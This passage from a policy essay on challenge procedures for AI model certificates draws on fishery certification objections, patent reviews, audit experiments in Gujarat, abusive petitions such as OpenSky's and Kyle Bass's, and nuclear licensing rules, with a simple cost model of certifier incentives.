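Other objections achieved less. An adjudicator dismissed one against Shetland's crab and scallop fishery in full after a hearing (Saving Seafood, 2018). A year later, another adjudicator dismissed all but one of the points against the Atlantic menhaden fishery and asked only for clearer language on that one (Saving Seafood, 2019). Objectors did better in January 2021, when an adjudicator told the assessor of an Australian orange roughy fishery to reconsider how national legislation affected its decision (MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues decision on objections to Australian orange roughy fishery*, 2021). That objection depended on how the law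 classified the species, a question a legal expert is well placed to judge.

One explanation for the low success rate is that the certifiers are usually right. They publish drafts and take comments before the final report, so they may already have corrected the worst mistakes by the time anyone can object. Some objectors may also think the MSC's standard itself is too lenient, but an adjudicator can't uphold an objection on that ground if the certifier applied the standard correctly.

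The other explanation is that the review is too deferential to find errors. MSC's *Independent adjudicator remands Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery determination* explains that the adjudicator asks whether the certifier made a mistake that would materially affect the outcome, and does not assess the fishery again. If a score depends on judgement, a certifier can be wrong about the fish and still have given acceptable reasons. If the adjudicator sends back a badly justified score, the certifier can keep the score and write a better justification. In a similarly deferential review of model M's certificate, the adjudicator might accept that a reasonable certifier could have chosen the 20 easy exercises, without asking whether model M helps novices break into computers.

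As with patent reviews, the success rate alone doesn't show how many wrong decisions the adjudicators missed. If five of 100 objections succeed, the adjudicators may have caught all five wrong decisions, or only five of 50. To find out, a scheme could take a random sample of dismissed objections and have new assessors repeat the assessments from the beginning, without telling them what the first certifier or the adjudicator decided. If the new assessors usually reached the same result as the certifiers, the certifiers were probably right. If the new assessors often disagreed with both the certifiers and one another, the standard would be too vague for any adjudicator to apply consistently.

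## Does the prospect of challenge make certification more rigorous?

Few objections to fishery certificates succeed, but certifiers may still do better work when they expect outsiders to check it. They could also become less careful if they assume someone else will find their mistakes. No study appears to have measured either effect for AI certifiers. The closest evidence comes from patents and from pollution audits in India, and a small model of a certifier's incentives helps interpret that evidence.

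### When care pays

Suppose a certifier can assess a model quickly or carefully. A quick assessment costs 1 unit of money and leaves a 20% chance that the certificate is flawed. A careful one costs 3 units and leaves a 5% chance. Each successful challenge costs the certifier L, through refunds, lost clients or perhaps the loss of its licence. Let q be the probability that someone successfully challenges a flawed certificate, and f the probability that someone successfully challenges a sound one. The certifier's expected costs are then:

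- Quick: 1 + L × (0.20q + 0.80f)
- Careful: 3 + L × (0.05q + 0.95f)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the careful assessment is cheaper only if

0.15 × (q − f) × L > 2

Care lowers the chance of a flaw by 0.15 and costs an extra 2. If L is 40, care is worth its cost only if q − f exceeds one third. If L is below about 13, care always costs more than it saves, even if challengers defeat every flawed certificate and no sound one.

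The table applies the formula to three procedures, all with L at 40.

| Procedure | q | f | Cost of quick assessment | Cost of careful assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Many successful challenges, poor accuracy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Perfect judges, few challengers | 0.3 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Under the second procedure, a quick certifier loses 46% of its certificates, compared with 14% under the first. It still has no reason to take more care, because careful certifiers lose nearly as many. Additional challenges encourage care only if they succeed more often against flawed certificates than against sound ones. In the third procedure, the judges are always right, but nobody challenges 70% of flawed certificates.

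These figures leave out the business a careful certifier loses if developers prefer lenient ones. If that loss were another 2 units, q − f would have to exceed two thirds.

Even a careful certifier would miss some flaws. USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) reports that 93% of findings against a patent relied on at least one document that the examiner had not considered. Of the US patent documents that challengers cited for the first time, 47% were outside the area an examiner could reasonably have been expected to search. An AI certifier is in a similar position when someone invents a new jailbreak a month after certification. Charging the certifier L in such a case would add the same amount to the cost of quick and careful work, so it would make certification more expensive but not more rigorous. A new attack may justify withdrawing the certificate,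 but penalising the certifier is justified only if it made an avoidable error.

### How challenges could make certification worse

A certifier may become less careful because it expects others to catch its errors. Suppose a careful assessment costs 2 more than a quick one and lowers the chance of a flawed certificate by 15 percentage points. Without a challenge procedure, a flawed certificate eventually leads to an accident that costs the certifier 20, so care saves it 3 on average (0.15 × 20), which is more than the extra 2 it spends. Now suppose a challenge procedure catches 80% of flawed certificates before the accident and costs the certifier only 5 each time. A flawed certificate then costs it 8 on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20), so care saves only 1.2 (0.15 × 8), and the certifier switches to quick assessments.

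This outcome is not necessarily bad, since the share of certificates with a flaw that nobody catches falls slightly, from 5% to 4%. But another 16% are wrong until someone challenges them, and customers rely on them in the meantime. To make care worthwhile again, each correction would have to cost the certifier about 12 instead of 5.

Certifiers can also protect themselves by making vaguer claims. Suppose L is 40 and challengers never defeat a sound certificate, but defeat 60% of flawed certificates that make a precise claim and 10% of those that make a vague one. A careful assessment with a precise claim then costs the certifier 4.2, while a quick one with a vague claim costs 1.8. The certifier would do best to write that it "found no evidence" of danger after three weeks of testing. The standard would therefore have to specify what a certificate claims, including the version, the setting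 and the level of risk.

Publishing less evidence has a similar effect. If a certifier keeps its test design private, an outsider can't show that the exercises were too easy, so q falls. The probability f may fall less, because a rival with a commercial motive may file a challenge on suspicion alone. A certifier that published its full methods would attract more well-founded challenges than a secretive competitor, and might look worse. Disclosure rules that apply to every certifier would remove this disadvantage.

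### The case for examining lightly

Some scholars think an approving body can sensibly do a fairly superficial review. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that US patent examiners, who then spent about 18 hours on each application, probably shouldn't spend much more. At most about 2% of patents were litigated, and he estimated that only about 5% were either litigated or licensed for royalties. Lawyers and experts could spend hundreds or thousands of hours on the few that mattered. Extra examination would mostly go to patents that nobody would ever use.

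Lemley supported this with a rough calculation. Doubling examination time would raise the annual cost of obtaining patents by $1.52 billion. He assumed that the extra time would stop 10% of patents from being granted and so save 10% of the $2.62 billion that companies spent on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. Even if it eliminated 46% of those costs, matching the share of patents that courts held invalid in final judgments on validity, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

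Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several of Lemley's assumptions with estimates from 3.9 million applications. They used the fact that examiners get less time per application when promoted. For AI inventions, the allowance falls from 45 hours at one junior grade to 23 at a senior one. Examiners grant more patents after promotion, and the additional patents seem weaker. When applicants also sought European and Japanese patents, those offices approved fewer of the inventions that senior US examiners had handled.

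From these patterns, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would reduce grants by 27% and litigation costs by 44%. The extra time would cost the office $660 million a year and save $904 million, so they concluded that the office should examine more thoroughly. But the savings include $301 million in applicants' legal fees. Without those fees, the savings would be $603 million, less than the cost. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out some harms of invalid patents, such as higher prices and obstacles to later inventions.

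They also estimated that doubling examination time would prevent 272 of the 378 patent office challenges that would otherwise arise from a year's applications. Careful examination can therefore replace many challenges. A certifier that cuts its testing budget because it expects outsiders to find the flaws may just be passing the cost on to them.

Lemley's argument is much weaker for AI models that could cause a catastrophe. Most bad patents do little harm, and a dispute usually reveals the important ones while a court can still remedy the harm. A wrong certificate for a widely used model could lead to harm on the day the model is released, and a later decision can't undo a major cyberattack.

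If one unit in the certifier model is $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lightest audit, careful assessment costs an extra $600,000. If only one flawed certificate in 20 leads to harm, that assessment is worth the money to society once the harm exceeds $80 million. If challengers also catch 80% of the flawed certificates before any harm occurs, the threshold rises to $400 million, still well below the $1 billion at which damage counts as catastrophic under Illinois law.

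Lemley's reasoning suits low-risk products. A certifier of 10,000 customer-service chatbots could reasonably check each one briefly and investigate further when somebody complains. But this approach would be a poor way to certify the few models that might help novices attack computer networks.

### What happened to inventors and patent examiners

In Europe, losing a challenge seems to discourage people from submitting weak patent applications. Anyone other than the owner can oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, and a panel of three examiners decides the case. *The disciplinary effect of post-grant review* (Nagler and Sorg, 2019) covers 29,009 oppositions filed between 1994 and 2010 and the later applications of 65,415 inventors. It counts a patent as invalidated if the panel revoked or narrowed it, which happened in about 70% of cases.

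Inventors who lose their patents may differ from those who keep them, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Nagler and Sorg instead used whether the examiner who originally granted the patent sat on the panel, which was close to random because it depended mainly on which other examiners were available. That examiner sat on the panel in 68% of cases, and their presence lowered the chance of invalidation by 4 to 7 percentage points. By comparing inventors whose panels did and did not include the original examiner, they could estimate the effect of losing a borderline patent.

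Inventors who lost a challenge to a patent filed about 20% fewer applications over the next decade. The entire decline was in applications where examiners found earlier documents that threatened the claim to a new invention. The number of stronger applications did not fall, and inventors did not switch to national patent offices. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another version of the estimate gives a fall of about half an application a year, which is very large for inventors who had averaged fewer than 0.6.

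These results concern applicants rather than examiners. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that loses a certificate and then submits fewer models with weak evidence. Certifiers would then have better submissions to assess, but this would not show that they assessed them more carefully. The study also gives a reason to keep the original assessor off the panel that hears a challenge. The original examiner may have understood the invention better than the others, but a challenger could hardly be expected to trust that explanation.

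US data provide more direct evidence about examiners. In *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) followed examiners' decisions from 2001 to 2017, a period that includes the start of IPR in 2012. They compared each examiner's grant rate before and after someone first challenged a patent that examiner had granted, adjusting for experience, pay grade and changes over time. The average grant rate was about 67%. Two years after the challenge, the examiner's rate had fallen by about 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. After a little over three years, it had fallen by about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant.

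Examiners may have become stricter with good applications as well as bad ones, so a lower grant rate does not prove greater accuracy. Frakes and Wasserman also knew when a challenge was filed but not whether it succeeded. Every examiner faced the prospect of IPR after 2012, so comparing examiners before and after their first challenge can't show how much the prospect alone changed their work.

Examiners reacted more strongly when the patent board overturned a rejection. Their grant rates rose by about 2 points after the first such reversal. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that this is partly because examiners take part in those appeals. An examiner meets senior colleagues to discuss the rejection, writes a defence of it and gets the application back after losing. In an IPR, the examiner who granted the patent has no role, and at the time of the study the office didn't forward the result. In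 the certifier model, L was close to zero for that examiner.

Challenges were also very rare. About 35 in every 100,000 patents faced one in the data, which include challenges filed up to March 2016. Patents from the quarter of examiners with the highest grant rates were slightly more likely to be challenged, but the difference was only weakly significant. Frakes and Wasserman recommended that the patent office send results to examiners and check more of the most lenient examiners' decisions.

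The office now tries to pass on the lessons through its Learning from Outcomes to Optimize Patents (LOOP) programme. The USPTO announced LOOP as a monthly training series starting in February 2026, in which supervisory examiners and patent judges discuss good examinations and possible errors found in later proceedings. According to Squires and Duffy, the programme has provided more than 4,200 hours of live training, and 86% of participants say it helps them in their daily work.

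Participants can find training helpful without making fewer mistakes afterwards, and the patent office has not published any measurement of how the training affects examination. It could measure this by training randomly chosen groups of examiners first and having outside experts compare their decisions with those of examiners not yet trained. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in *Intellectual Property* that the patent office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 pilot programmes to decide whether to expand them.

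### Random re-audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that checking can make private auditors more honest comes from an experiment with no challengers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire an auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for about half of the factories and compared them with the rest.

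The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them, and hardly anyone checked their work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

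The experiment changed four things:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- **Re-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the re-checks earned more.

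Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The reforms reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

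Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the re-checks contributed. They argue that re-checks alone would have been a weak incentive, because an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. If AI developers continue to choose and pay their certifiers, adding random re-audits or a right of challenge may achieve much less than the Gujarat reforms did.

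### Could random re-audits replace challenges?

Unlike challenges, random re-audits cover certificates that no rival or researcher has a reason to contest, and nobody can use them to harass a particular developer. They also show how often a certifier is wrong, which the results of challenges can't. But the certification scheme has to pay for them. If each re-audit costs as much as a careful assessment, checking one certificate in five adds 0.6 units to the average cost of a certificate.

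Suppose a re-audit detects 90% of flawed certificates and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If the scheme re-audits 20% of certificates, q is 0.18 and f is 0.01. The gap between them is 0.17, about half of what is needed to make a certifier take care when L is 40. The scheme would have to re-audit about 40% of certificates or raise the penalty to about 80. It could re-audit every certificate for the few most dangerous models.

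Re-audits also tend to repeat the original test. This was enough in Gujarat, where the main problem was auditors reporting false readings, which a second measurement of the same chimney could expose. But if an AI certifier uses 20 capture-the-flag exercises that are all too easy, an honest re-auditor who runs the same 20 will get the same reassuring result. An outsider may question the choice of exercises or find a jailbreak that neither assessor thought of. A re-auditor allowed to design its own tests could do this too, but disagreements would then be harder to interpret because the second test might be the flawed one.

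Re-auditors need to be independent of the certifier. The GAO found that supervisors' reviews of patent examiners probably overstate how well the examiners follow quality standards. Gujarat avoided this problem by using engineering colleges, which never competed for the audits they checked. In AI, few organisations have the necessary expertise, and many of them already work for the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality.

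A scheme could use both challenges and re-audits. Suppose that challengers defeat 30% of flawed certificates and 5% of sound ones, a gap of 0.25. With L at 40, neither these challenges nor the 20% re-audits would be enough on their own to make care worthwhile. If the two work independently, they defeat about 43% of flawed certificates and 6% of sound ones between them. The gap is then 0.37, just enough to make the careful assessment cheaper.

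## How can challengers abuse the procedure, and what deters them?

A right of challenge makes certifiers more careful only if challengers usually file because they have found a flaw. Some challengers gain from filing even when they lose, as a drug company does when its petition delays a generic competitor. Each such gain depends on a particular feature of the procedure.

| Gain from a losing challenge | Feature that creates it |
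|---|---|
| A rival's delay | The approval has no effect until someone decides the challenge |
| A payment to withdraw | The challenger can end the case at any time |
| A fall in the target's share price | The accusation becomes public before anyone has checked it |
| Confidential information | The developer has to show the challenger its evidence |
| Publicity | A formal filing makes an accusation look more credible |
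| Exhaustion of a small opponent | The developer must answer every filing, and the challenger can keep filing |

A rival could challenge model M's certificate to get confidential information. If it claimed that the tests were too easy, it could lose the case and still learn the test design and how M's safeguards work. Letting only independent experts see this material would remove most of the gain. A rival that wanted publicity could have its sales staff tell customers that M's certificate was "under challenge". A certifier could prevent this by announcing only the challenges it had decided to review, but customers would then learn of real problems later.

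Before Congress created inter partes review, a 2008 Senate report quoted by C4IP warned that a large manufacturer might force small patent holders into expensive proceedings and wait "until they run out of money". At the median cost, defending a patent against three petitions up to the hearing takes just over $1 million. C4IP also cites a 2018 study by Carlson and Schultz, which found that 56% of Apple's petitions challenged claims that Apple had challenged before. Some of these repeat petitions may have been innocent, because the patent office limits the length of a petition and companies often split their arguments between several.

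### OpenSky's petition against VLSI

In 2021 a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay $2.2 billion for infringing two semiconductor patents owned by VLSI Technology. Intel had already asked the patent office to review the patents, but the office had used its discretion to refuse, mainly because the trial was approaching. A few months after the verdict, a little-known company, OpenSky Industries, filed a petition against one of the patents, copying much of it from Intel's petition. Another newcomer, Patent Quality Assurance (PQA), challenged the other patent. The office opened both reviews, and Intel joined them.

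OpenSky then offered to undermine its own petition if VLSI paid, and it also sought money from Intel. According to USPTO (2023), Kathi Vidal, then the office's director, found in October 2022 that OpenSky had abused the process "in an attempt to extract payment" from both companies. She also found that it had violated her orders and committed misconduct over the exchange of evidence. In December she dismissed OpenSky and PQA from their cases, according to Jones Day's *Director Vidal Removes OpenSky and PQA from VLSI IPRs, Orders Sanctions* (2023).

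Vidal let the reviews continue because the petitions had strong merits. The reviews invalidated both patents, as RPX's *Full Federal Circuit Declines to Revisit VLSI Verdict Reversal* (2024) reports. An appeals court separately overturned the $2.2 billion verdict in December 2023. The patent office might never have examined Intel's arguments if a company seeking a payoff had not copied them.

In February 2023 Vidal restored OpenSky as a party and ordered it to pay part of VLSI's legal fees. She called the award a punishment for OpenSky rather than a reward for VLSI (IPWatchdog, *In Latest OpenSky Order, Vidal Awards VLSI Attorney Fees*, 2023). The award covered only the time VLSI's lawyers had spent dealing with the abusive conduct and came to $413,264, or 84% of what VLSI had requested (Bloomberg Law, *Vidal Awards VLSI $413,000 in Attorneys’ Fees Against OpenSky*, 2024).

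VLSI told the appeals court that the sanctions had, if anything, rewarded the misconduct, according to Kass's *VLSI Urges Fed. Circ. To Punish OpenSky After Vidal Didn't* (2024). The jury had valued the infringement of this one patent at $675 million, so the sanctions award was comparatively small. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of extracting $10 million. Even if it were sure to be fined $413,000 and spent $150,000 on a petition, its expected income of $1 million would exceed those expenses. A company created for a single case may also have no money to pay the fine.

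OpenSky has appealed too. It argues, among other things, that no statute explicitly allows the director to award legal fees, that the constitution protects a reasonable petition, and that Vidal did not give proper notice (Fed Circuit Blog's *VLSI Technology LLC v. OpenSky Industries, LLC*). In May 2026 the judges suggested that they might not have jurisdiction to review the sanctions (Kass's *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga* (2026)). OpenSky was still asking the court to cancel the award in June (Bloomberg Government's *VLSI Patent Challenger’s $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal* (2026)), and the court had published no opinion by early August. A law on AI certification could avoid much of this dispute by defining the forbidden conduct and stating who may impose which penalties.

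### Kyle Bass's petitions against drug patents

Kyle Bass, a hedge fund manager, began challenging drug patents in 2015 through the Coalition for Affordable Drugs. He said he wanted to make medicines cheaper by removing weak patents. The coalition acknowledged that the challenges were also part of an investment strategy, and drug companies suspected him of short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

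On the day Bass filed the first petition, shares in the patent's owner, Acorda Therapeutics, fell by 9.65%, according to *Attack of the Shorting Bass* (Sidak and Skog, 2016). Anyone who had sold $10 million of borrowed shares just beforehand would have been $965,000 ahead by the evening. Six months later, the patent board refused to review the patent, and over three days the shares rose 18% more than expected from the wider market's movement. A short seller could therefore have made money from the filing but lost it by keeping the position open until the decision.

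The effect did not last. Sidak and Skog compared the share price after each of 24 filings with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Shares did worse than expected on the day of each of the first six filings, but of only four of the next 18. Investors had probably learned that a petition from Bass was not strong evidence against a patent. A newcomer with no record might still move a share price once or twice.

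Celgene, another target, asked the board to dismiss the petitions against it. It argued that Bass's reasons were illegitimate even if his challenges were sound, because he wanted to profit and had no competing product. Six judges unanimously refused in September 2015. They wrote in *Coalition for Affordable Drugs VI, LLC v. Celgene Corporation* (Tierney, 2015) that profit is "at the heart of nearly every patent" and nearly every review, so an economic motive is not in itself an abuse. Congress had let anyone but a patent's owner file a petition, and Celgene had not alleged that the petitions lacked merit.

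Some of Bass's challenges were right. The board later found nearly all the claims in two of Celgene's patents obvious, and an appeals court agreed in July 2019 (Prost, in *Celgene Corp. v. Peter*). In total, the coalition got claims invalidated in nine of its 33 petitions (27%), and in 50% of those that the board agreed to review, according to Managing IP's *PTAB issues last Coalition for Affordable Drugs written decision*. (Harness IP (2017) cites a report by a company that Bass's partner led, which lists 34 petitions but also nine successes.) In fiscal 2025, 22% of all petitions ended with at least one claim unpatentable. The periods and types of patent differ, but Bass's record does not look like that of someone who filed without caring whether he was right.

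It is unclear whether Bass made money. The partner's report did not examine the financial returns, according to the legal reporter Matthew Bultman.

### The petition about Cassava Sciences

In August 2021 a lawyer petitioned the FDA to halt trials of simufilam, an experimental Alzheimer's drug made by Cassava Sciences. His clients, the neuroscientist David Bredt and the cardiologist Geoffrey Pitt, believed that someone had manipulated images and data in the research behind the drug. They had also bet against Cassava's shares, which fell by about 31% in a day once the petition became public. The petition contested permission to test the drug on people rather than a final approval.

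The FDA refused the petition in February 2022. It did not decide whether the allegations were true, because its rules do not let people use a citizen petition to request an investigation. A reader who saw only the refusal could easily have concluded that two short sellers had made a baseless accusation.

Later events further supported their concerns. In 2023 the journal *Science* obtained a report by the City University of New York on Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor there who had done much of the research with Cassava. The investigators found signs of misconduct but could not fully resolve the allegations because Wang did not provide the original data. In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, to settle the US securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors about trial results. Federal prosecutors charged Wang with fraud in 2024 but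 dropped the case in 2025. Simufilam failed in two large trials, and Cassava stopped developing it for Alzheimer's.

None of this proves every allegation in the petition, and many Alzheimer's drugs backed by honest research fail. But Bredt and Pitt raised a question that deserved investigation, and they might not have spent as much time on the papers if they hadn't stood to profit.

### Bad motives and bad challenges

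A certifier should judge the evidence separately from the person who submits it. If a short seller files a transcript in which a certified model helps a novice break into a network, the certifier can rerun the attack, and the result won't depend on who filed the transcript. The short seller's motive matters more if they report what an anonymous employee said, because the certifier then has to rely on the short seller's honesty.

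The certifier should also be able to continue a case without the challenger. This would protect the public if the challenger misbehaved, and it would give developers much less reason to pay challengers to withdraw. The patent office can already do this after a settlement, but it usually closes the case, even though some of the patents are probably invalid.

If a challenger drops out, someone else has to argue the case. Intel took over the case against VLSI. When Bass's coalition took no part in Celgene's appeal, the patent office stepped in to defend the board's decision (Celgene, 2020). An AI certification scheme would need a lawyer and some technical staff to do this, because a model's users will seldom include a company as able and willing to take over as Intel was.

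### Penalties and other remedies after filing

The simplest form of cost-shifting makes the loser pay the winner's costs, but it deters challengers with strong cases more than rivals who profit from delay. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of winning and would gain no money from it. If losing means paying the developer's $350,000 in costs, the researcher expects to lose $70,000 by filing and probably won't file. A rival with only a 10% chance of winning expects to pay $315,000, but would still file if the delay were worth $10 million to it.

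Making challengers pay the other side's costs for misconduct, as in OpenSky's case, is much safer. If the certifier wrongly ordered 1% of honest challengers to pay $413,000, each honest challenger would face an expected cost of about $4,000. Even that could frighten someone with no savings, so the certifier should have to prove deliberate abuse and take the challenger's means into account. It should also be able to pursue whoever funded or directed an abusive challenge, since a shell company could otherwise ignore the order.

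Courts sometimes make lawyers pay as well. In 2026 an appeals court upheld an award of over $200,000 against a company and its attorney for repeatedly filing patent suits only to force settlements (Clark Hill's *NPE Attorney Liable for Defendant's Attorney Fees* (2026)). That case involved a patent owner, but courts could penalize lawyers who bring abusive challenges in the same way. If judges also penalized ordinary mistakes, though, challengers with little money would struggle to find a lawyer.

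Requiring approval of settlements would be a more direct way to stop challengers from taking payment to withdraw. The certifier would see every agreement, including those that compensate the challenger with consultancy work or free computing. An honest challenger might no longer be able to recover expenses through a private deal, so the rules should allow repayment of documented costs.

Summary dismissal, a quick rejection without a full review, saves both sides money. It is fairly safe when nobody can reproduce the attack or when the attack would not contradict the certificate. Dismissing a filing because of its author's motive would have excluded the sound petitions against Celgene. Amateurs may present good evidence badly, so they should get one chance to correct a filing. If someone uses the wrong form, as Bredt and Pitt in effect did, the certifier should pass the evidence to whoever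 can investigate it.

Competition law could punish a large developer that used baseless challenges to keep rivals off the market. US courts generally protect lawsuits and petitions to the government unless they are objectively baseless and meant to harm a competitor through the process itself. A rival with one reasonable argument could therefore escape liability even if it filed mainly to cause delay. An honest researcher who filed a challenge would be unlikely to lose an antitrust suit over it, but defending against one could still be expensive.

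A public record of each challenger's filings and results would cost very little. Investors seem to have adjusted to Bass's record without any penalty being imposed, and customers could do the same with a developer that had lost nine of the ten challenges it filed. But a simple count of filings would make a productive research group look like a nuisance, so the record should show how many attacks the certifier reproduced. Researchers who fear retaliation should be able to appear under a pseudonym if the certifier knows who they are.

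### Abuse in a small AI industry

Only a few companies develop leading AI models, and each has the staff and computing power to test the others' products. This makes them capable challengers, but each also has a reason not to challenge the others, who could retaliate. Suppose developer A finds a flaw in developer B's model. A expects to gain $20 million in sales if B loses its certificate, but also expects B to respond with a challenge that would cost A $30 million. A will stay silent even if the flaw is real. Rivals do sometimes speak up, as Amazon did about Fable 5, though it took its evidence to officials privately. If two developers do challenge each other, they may agree to drop both cases without payment, so a rule on settlements should cover such agreements.

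AI assistants also make filings much cheaper to write. If a plausible challenge costs $20 to produce, someone could file a thousand for $20,000, and a developer that spent five hours at $200 an hour on each reply would pay $1 million. The certifier can prevent this expense by asking for a reply only after it has reproduced an attack. It should not reject filings just because an assistant wrote them, since honest challengers who can't afford a lawyer will benefit most from that help.

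The evidence in a challenge can itself be dangerous. To prove that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, a researcher might have to submit the advice and the prompt that produced it. If the certifier published all filings, as patent offices normally do, a criminal could collect working attacks from its website, and a malicious challenger could use the procedure to publicise one. The certifier should therefore publish a short description of each challenge and keep the attack secret at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. Some biological details should stay secret permanently. But secrecy would also allow anyone who knows about a serious unpublished challenge to trade on it. People with access to the evidence should have to disclose their investments and agree not to trade shares in companies the challenge affects.

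### When the developer abuses its position

Developers can also use their money and control over access to silence critics. Cassava sued Bredt, Pitt and several other critics for defamation in November 2022. The suit failed in 2024, but the critics had to defend themselves for more than a year. A researcher with a sound challenge to an AI certificate might withdraw it rather than face a similar suit.

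A developer can use a reasonable question about who funds its critics to justify much broader demands. In 2025, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI the following year of breaking SB 53. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, but the demands went well beyond funding. If challengers had to tell the certifier who was paying them, a developer would have less excuse for demanding a small group's correspondence.

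Banning a critic's account costs a company less than suing. The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an AI image company, banned him several times while he was showing that its model could reproduce images from well-known films. Confidentiality terms can prevent criticism altogether. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

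The certifier can't always tell at first whether a banned user is a researcher or a criminal. It could let the ban stand but require the developer to give the certifier access to the same version of the model, so that someone can repeat the test. As with bug bounties, confidentiality terms should not stop anyone from reporting to the certifier. A developer that sues over a good-faith challenge and loses should pay the challenger's legal costs. The hearing should be early so that the researcher doesn't run out of money first. If a developer refuses to let the certifier repeat an attack, the certifier should be free to assume that the attack works.

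## Who should be allowed to challenge, and with what evidence?

Protecting researchers from legal action by developers achieves little if the certifier won't accept their challenges. Anyone can oppose a patent in Europe or ask for a patent review in the United States, but a US challenger who loses can appeal only if the patent injures them. The US nuclear regulator grants hearings to people who have something at stake and can support a specific objection. Under the EU's AI Act, only a panel of selected experts can issue a qualified alert about a general-purpose model.

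### Four rules on standing

Anyone except the owner can oppose a European patent in the nine months after it is granted, and they need no personal interest in the outcome. The European Patent Office's highest board held in 1999 that a person may normally file on behalf of someone who stays unnamed. The chair of the panel that decides the case is never the person who chaired the original examination. The office reports that opponents challenged 2.1% of granted patents in 2025, and that a standard case with one opponent took 19.1 months on average. In 2023 the office revoked 38% of opposed patents, narrowed about 32% and left 30% unchanged, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office*.

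The European patent rule lets almost anyone file a challenge. The main limit is a nine-month deadline, which lets patent owners know fairly soon whether they face a challenge at the patent office. The deadline wrongly excludes anyone who finds a decisive document in the tenth month, who then has to go to court instead.

Members of the public can ask the US patent office to review a patent, but not all of them can appeal the result in federal court. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, asked the office to re-examine a patent on human embryonic stem cells held by the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF). The office upheld the patent. In 2014, in *Consumer Watchdog v. WARF*, the Federal Circuit dismissed the nonprofit's appeal without considering whether the patent was valid. Consumer Watchdog did not claim to work with stem cells or plan to, so it had not suffered the kind of injury that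 the US constitution requires of anyone who brings a case to federal court. The dispute arose under an older review procedure, but the court later applied the same reasoning to inter partes review (IPR).

The constitutional rule is meant to keep courts out of abstract disagreements. In patent review it also makes appeals lopsided. An owner who loses a patent is always injured and can always appeal, but if the office wrongly sides with the owner against a nonprofit challenger, the mistake may stand. Either side can appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO), and most of the reversals it tracks favour the challenger, which suggests that challengers' ability to appeal matters. In 9.9% of the measured cases in 2025, the EPO's appeal boards found the invention obvious and revoked a patent that the examiners had upheld. They revoked other upheld patents for different reasons. They restored a patent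 that the examiners had revoked in only 1.5% of the measured cases.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires much more of people who want a hearing on a reactor licence. They must establish standing and submit at least one admissible "contention" (10 CFR 2.309), as the U.S. Court of Appeals' *Beyond Nuclear v NRC* (2024) explains. A contention is a specific point of dispute that matters to the licensing decision. The petitioner must support it with facts or expert opinion and identify the part of the application that is wrong or missing.

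The NRC adopted this threshold in 1989 after years of slow hearings. Until then, petitioners had to state their objections clearly but needed no evidence, and some copied objections from cases about other reactors. In one case described in the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, opponents proposed 500 contentions. The judges admitted 60, and after two years of negotiation the parties litigated only about 10.

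Critics of the 1989 rule predicted that it would be "virtually impossible" to get a contention admitted. The NRC replied that petitioners did not have to prove their case at this stage, and that a single fact or expert opinion could be enough. The critics seem to have been too pessimistic. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the NRC kept the threshold when it revised its hearing rules in 2026, and that it expects to grant hearing requests in about 60% of the roughly 15 proceedings a year that attract them. As with patent reviews, though, that figure excludes anyone the threshold deterred from filing.

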